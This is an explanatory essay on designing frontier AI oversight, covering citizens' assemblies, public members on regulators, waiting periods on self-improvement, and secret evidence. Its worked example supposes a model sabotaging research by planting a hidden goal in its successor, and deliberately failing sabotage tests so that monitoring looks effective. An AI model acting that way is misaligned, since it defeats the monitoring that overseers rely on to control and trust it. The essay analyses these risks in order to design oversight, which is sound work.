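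| EU scientific panel | Advice and alerts | Up to 60 independent experts | European Commission | If the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model | Can alert the Commission |
| EU advisory forum | Advice | Stakeholder representatives and official bodies | European Commission | No special access | None |
| European Commission | Enforcement | Officials | EU institutions | Legal right to evaluate | Can require restriction or withdrawal |
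| UK and US institutes | Testing | Specialist staff | Governments | By agreement with developers | None |
| Independent evaluators | Testing | Specialist staff | Their own organisations | By agreement with developers | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Standards, perhaps testing | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointing Anthropic's directors | Trustees from several fields | Existing trustees | Terms not public | Indirect, through the board |
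| Meta's Oversight Board | Rulings on posts | Lawyers, journalists and others | Originally Meta and the co-chairs; now the Board and its trustees | Depends on Meta | None over AI models |

None of these bodies reserves a seat for a lay member. The EU's advisory forum comes closest, because consumer or worker organisations can speak there for part of the public. However, those organisations are stakeholder representatives and have no vote on what happens to a model. These bodies therefore offer no direct evidence of how well lay members would oversee frontier AI.

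Few oversight bodies have both broad membership and access to unreleased models. The UN panel has members from 37 countries and many disciplines but works from existing research, while the institutes and evaluators that examine unreleased models employ mainly technical specialists. A sociologist on the panel might raise a question that no tester has considered but have no way to get it tested.

The specialists come from a small circle. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and left for a senior post at CAISI's predecessor. According to 李, Christiano now advises CAISI, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and is a possible scientific adviser to the planned Standards Authority. Few people have comparable expertise, so each appointment may be sensible on its own. But if the same people advise the company, the government tester and the standards body, each body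 is less likely to catch the others' mistakes.

Only the Commission can legally restrict a frontier model, and only in the EU market. In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns, according to Hashim and colleagues, but the legislature had not yet acted on it. Elsewhere, a tester who finds a serious danger mostly has to rely on the developer to act.

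## Dividing frontier AI oversight between experts and lay members

No existing body that oversees frontier AI reserves a seat for a lay member, but several people have proposed ways to give the public a formal role. Their proposals differ mainly in what lay members would decide. A good test of each proposal is how well it would work for a decision that is technical, urgent and partly secret.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

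In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX publicly supported the idea. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who argues that inclusive groups make better decisions, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, doubt that such agreement is enough. They argue that each company fears its rivals will keep racing, and that the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

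They compare the situation to a stag hunt. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller and safer meal. All of them would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that somebody else will. The stag represents AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

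Such a hunt can easily fail even when each hunter is fairly reliable. In a hypothetical example, a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, so a hunter should stay only if the chance that everyone else stays is above 75%. If four other hunters each stay 90% of the time, independently, that chance is just 66%, and leaving is the better choice. If inspections raised each hunter's reliability to 95%, the chance would rise to 81% and staying would be the better choice.

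Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need a way to check on one another and a witness they all believe. Independent evaluators inside the companies could do the checking, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who were brought in by a company and apply its own risk thresholds. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

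Such an assembly would not be selling a product or defending a national lead. It might also express a view that governments have ignored. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. An assembly could go further than a poll by working out what people would give up for more safety.

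However, the plan works only if every government prefers a shared slowdown to winning the race. Hendrix quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this may prefer to win, even if it is certain that its rivals will cooperate. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the others do, and a trusted witness would not persuade it to slow down. Landemore and Tang reject that description of the race, but whether they are right depends on which outcome the governments prefer.

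The assembly might also struggle to win trust. If 100 seats were divided among countries by population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States, whose government has already voted against the UN's scientific panel. Some members might not be free to criticise their own country's companies. The assembly would also have to rely on evaluators to learn whether a company was cheating, so it would be better at judging what pace is acceptable than whether companies had kept to it. The idea has organised support from a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI, which wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

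### A council that chooses constitutions

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, would give lay members a narrower task. Some developers train their models to follow a "constitution", a document setting out values and rules. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

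Council members would receive a three-month briefing on AI, then serve for two years. They would choose among draft constitutions from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would check each draft for gaps and risks and study how models trained on it behave. It could also reconvene the council if AI advanced so far that a constitution no longer worked.

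The task suits lay members because choosing a model's values depends largely on value judgments, and judging a draft is easier than writing one. Federal contracts also give companies a reason to comply without a new legal duty. Frazier expects other customers to prefer the approved models too, which would extend the council's influence beyond government.

The council's weak point is its sources of information. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and the companies would write many of the draft constitutions. After three months of training, members might share the industry's outlook before they considered any constitutions. Frazier could reduce this risk by letting critics of the industry prepare half of the training materials and guaranteeing that some of the drafts came from outside the industry.

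Choosing a constitution also leaves the most dangerous questions open. A constitution can prohibit a model from helping with cyberattacks, but only tests can show whether the model follows that rule. The council would have no say in whether a company trains a stronger model.

### Values beforehand and review afterwards

A more modest design would keep lay members out of urgent technical work. Before any crisis, a citizens' assembly would decide how much risk society should accept and for what benefits. It could also set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would investigate incidents and act within those limits, and an assembly would later judge whether they had stayed within them.

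This fits the speed at which assemblies work. The French climate assembly took nine months to turn an emissions target into proposals, which is far too slow for responding to a cyberattack but reasonable for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Legislatures are also slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. An assembly that finished its work in advance would not cause delays, and it would seldom need to see secrets.

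But instructions written in advance may not fit a later case. If the assembly says only that risks must be "acceptable", specialists will decide what that means. If it sets a precise limit, a new model may be dangerous in a way the limit doesn't cover. A later review can expose a bad decision but may not be able to undo it. The design therefore needs someone from outside the profession who can object while the specialists are still deciding.

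### A specialist regulator with public seats

Public members of a permanent regulator could do that. They would see the evidence as it came in and gain experience over several cases, which members of a temporary assembly cannot do. Britain's embryo regulator has worked with a lay majority for decades.

An AI regulator would need strong powers for those seats to be worth having. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation that would supply many of them. According to a summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or further internal training. Evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Companies would also have to wait before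 using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and could not pass certain levels of capability without matching progress on safety.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). These evaluators might come to share the company's outlook, so a public member who never works there would be a useful check on them.

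Studies of medical boards have not shown that extra public seats make a board stricter. A public member with one vote, no staff and no technical training may approve whatever the specialists recommend. Giving such members more votes would usually make the panel less accurate on factual questions. They need a different power, such as the right to make someone else check a finding.

### What a waiting period would achieve

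Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then build even better ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The evaluator METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

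A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers can keep using the older one. Suppose the new model would make their work 50% faster. In 90 days with the old model, they would do work that takes 60 days with the new one, so they would lose 30 days. On the same assumption, they would lose about five days from a 14-day wait. The wait is therefore more useful for testing than for slowing development.

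In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He imagines that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six 90-day waits would total nearly 18 months. Häggström had already argued that companies should stop rather than slow down. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

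The rule also has two gaps. Anthropic's wait starts when training ends, but a company can use a partly trained model before then. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research, some of which may make models more capable. Evaluators inside the company would have to record how the company uses the new model, starting before the official wait.

A company should not run this process for itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason to have someone else set the thresholds and make the decision, though it doesn't make Amodei's proposal wrong.

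### One decision, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a much stronger model and wants to use it to build the next one. The schedule below combines an assembly that sets values in advance with a specialist regulator that has public members. The numbers of people and days are illustrative, and no government has tried this arrangement.

| Step | Who does it | People | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
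|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set acceptable risk | Citizens' assembly | 100 members, 12 staff | Six weekends, before the wait | Six weekends, before the wait |
| Measure capabilities and safeguards | Regulator's testers and evaluators inside the company | 30 testers, 6 evaluators | Days 1–25 | Days 1–35 |
| Read the findings and demand a review | Public members | 3 members, 3 staff | Days 26–30 | Days 36–45 |
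| Review disputed findings | Specialists from other fields | 8 reviewers | Days 31–45 | Days 46–65 |
| Decide and answer objections | Expert commissioners | 5 commissioners, 4 staff | Days 46–50 | Days 66–72 |
| Check any repairs | Regulator's testers | 30 testers | Days 51–60 | Days 73–90 |
| Audit the decision | National audit office and a new lay panel | 6 auditors, 24 residents | Within six months | Within six months |

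One danger is that the model could sabotage the work, for instance by giving its successor a hidden goal. The company monitors the model to catch this. The assembly therefore has to decide, among other things, what share of sabotage attempts could go unnoticed before the risk became unacceptable. Members need to hear what each answer would cost. To show with 95% confidence that monitoring misses less than a share m of attempts, testers need n tests without a single miss, where

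(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A limit of 5% requires 59 tests, and a limit of 1% requires 299. If each test takes one person two days, the 1% limit would use about 80% of the 30 testers' time in the 25 days that a 60-day wait allows for measurement. The assembly might still choose it. Whether the extra safety is worth that much of the testers' time is a value question, but members need these figures to answer it sensibly.

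Suppose they choose 5%. The testers order a copy of the model to sabotage 100 research tasks, and the company's monitoring catches it 99 times. Allowing for chance, the testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 4.7%, so the company seems to pass. (The result would mean less if the model had deliberately sabotaged the tasks clumsily to make the monitoring look good, and the testers would have to look for signs of that.)

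Then an employee tells one of the public members that engineers often switch off the monitoring for small, urgent jobs. The testers had checked how well the monitoring worked but not how often people used it. Two of the three public members demand a review, which is enough to require one. The reviewers include an accident investigator and a financial auditor, who are used to comparing official procedures with what staff do. They find from the company's records that 15% of jobs ran without monitoring. If sabotage in those jobs would always go unnoticed, and monitoring misses 1% of attempts in the rest, the total miss rate is about 16%, more than three times the limit.

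The five commissioners refuse permission on day 72 of a 90-day wait. The company takes ten days to make the monitoring impossible to switch off, the testers spend six days checking the repair, and the commissioners approve the model on day 88. A 60-day wait would have ended before the testers could finish.

The public members changed the outcome without voting on a technical finding. They passed on specific information the specialists didn't have, and reviewers with different training checked it. The example favours the public members because the employee was right. If the story had been false, the review would have taken 20 days without benefit, though the wait would still have ended on time.

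The law has to set out what happens if the commissioners miss the deadline. If the company can then go ahead automatically, it has a reason to answer the testers slowly. If it needs explicit permission, a slow or hostile regulator can block a model by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to require permission but allow the regulator only one extension, of perhaps 30 days, with published reasons. An extension would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China.

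The assembly's limit may also not cover the new model's risks if the model has an ability that nobody mentioned to the assembly's members. In that case, the regulator could recall 24 of them for a weekend during the review and ask how much of the new risk they would accept, so that the commissioners would not have to guess.

Afterwards, the audit office would check computer records to see whether the company had used the model to work on its successor during the wait. It would also compare the testers' predictions with what happened. The new lay panel of 24 residents would judge whether the commissioners had kept within the assembly's limit. None of them should be former assembly members, who might be reluctant to admit that the limit was unclear.

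Approval should not protect the company from lawsuits. Otherwise, a company that had hidden the gaps in its monitoring could tell a court that a panel including members of the public had approved its model. Amodei holds that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

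### When the evidence is secret

Some evidence about a model will be too dangerous to publish. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

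Withholding the methods is reasonable because criminals could use them before banks and governments have replaced the weak systems. But outsiders then have to trust the companies' account. For example, the companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but nobody can check this without the dates.

According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be true, since a serious threat need not be immediate. A lay person with access to the evidence could have asked officials to explain the apparent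 conflict without understanding any of the mathematics.

One way to provide that access is to give every lay member a security clearance, which requires a government background investigation. This is practical for three public members, who could get clearances before taking office, but it would work badly for an assembly of 100. Some people would refuse the investigation or fail it, and those who distrust the government might be the most likely to refuse, so the remaining members would no longer represent the public. Officials could also use the process to exclude a critic, unless a judge could review clearance denials.

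An assembly could instead have a few members cleared to read the secret evidence and tell the others whether it supports the public summary. A larger group would be more likely to notice flaws, but also more likely to leak. If one member in ten would notice a particular flaw, the chance that the group includes such a person is 41% with five members and 72% with 12. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking the evidence, the risk of a leak rises from about 5% to 11%. The other members would also have to trust colleagues who couldn't explain their reasons.

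Delayed publication requires no clearances. The regulator would give the audit office a complete, sealed copy of the evidence on the day of the decision and publish it after, say, 18 months. Only a judge could extend the delay. Officials who know that people will eventually read the file have a reason to be honest, but publication comes too late to correct the decision. The right delay depends on the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, but other organisations may take longer, and instructions for making a biological weapon might never be safe to publish.

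For the decision about a successor model, it is probably best to give security clearance to the three public members and publish the file later. The assembly can do most of its work without access to secret information. Its members need to know that a model might break widely used encryption and roughly how much damage that would do, but not how the model would break it.

### Design choices and signs of failure

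Lay members could formally hold all these powers and still achieve little. Seven design choices matter most, and an outsider could detect a failure in each without seeing secret documents. The numbers in the table are again illustrative.

| Choice | Possible rule | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | An independent commission chooses public members from a randomly drawn pool of volunteers | Seats stay empty for more than three months, or a new government replaces most members at once |
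| Staff and budget | Public members hire three staff, with funding fixed for five years | The budget falls after an unpopular decision, or members' reports copy the regulator's wording |
| Paid time | Members receive a normal professional wage, and employers must keep their jobs open | Attendance falls, or nearly all members are retired |
| Conflicts of interest | Members declare payments to themselves and their organisations, and cannot work for a developer for two years after leaving | Journalists find undeclared funding, or former members take jobs with developers |
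| Minority reports | Dissenting members publish their reasons on the day of the decision | Dissents appear weeks late, or every decision in a disputed field is unanimous |
| Duty to answer objections | Commissioners reply in writing to each objection before they decide | Replies repeat stock phrases, or the same objection returns in case after case |
| Limits on frivolous objections | Two members must agree, and they can demand four reviews a year | Members use all their reviews by spring, or never demand one |

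Appointment rules come first because a hostile appointer can get around most of the others. A company or minister who chooses the public members can pick people who will never demand a review. Random selection from a pool of volunteers makes this harder, although the volunteers will probably care more about AI than most people do. Someone should check the pool for ties to developers before the draw, because checking afterwards would let officials discard names they disliked.

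Developers could fund the regulator through a compulsory levy, provided that the money goes to the treasury and the amount does not depend on the regulator's decisions. Paying the 100 lay assembly members $300 a day for 12 days would cost $360,000. The 30 testers would cost far more, so cutting the assembly would save very little.

Pay and job protection also affect who can serve. A nurse or a delivery driver can rarely take ten days off at short notice to read test reports, but a retired lawyer can. Without pay and job protection, the public seats would go mostly to people who are already comfortable in official meetings. They may do the work well, but they are less likely to know how a failure would affect someone with less money.

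Conflict-of-interest rules have to be looser for experts than for lay members. So many experts on frontier models have worked for a developer that excluding them all could leave the regulator without competent testers. The regulator could still bar experts who own shares in a developer and keep recent employees away from cases involving their old company. Lay members can face a strict ban because there is no similar shortage of candidates among the general public.

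Minority reports and the duty to answer objections work best together, because a dissent is easy to ignore if nobody has to answer it, and readers who never see the objection will find the official reply hard to judge. In the invented case, the commissioners would have to say whether they accepted the 15% figure, what evidence they relied on, and what would change their minds. They could put any secret details in a sealed annex and publish the rest. Replying takes up experts' time, which is one reason to limit how many objections members can raise.

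That limit is hard to set because a false alarm and a valuable objection may look the same until someone investigates. Members who demand a review should therefore name the finding they dispute and the evidence that would settle the matter. Reviews that change the outcome could be exempt from the limit, which would reward careful objections and let members keep raising them in a year with many real problems. Rival companies might give members complaints to delay a competitor, so members should disclose where an objection came from, while protecting the names of employees who might lose their jobs.

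Outsiders can also learn from how often reviews succeed. If a quarter of objections deserved to change the outcome, ten rejections in a row would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. A run like that would suggest that the public members were objecting to the wrong things or that the reviewers were too close to the testers. To find out which, the audit office could give a few rejected objections to a new team without telling it what the first reviewers decided.
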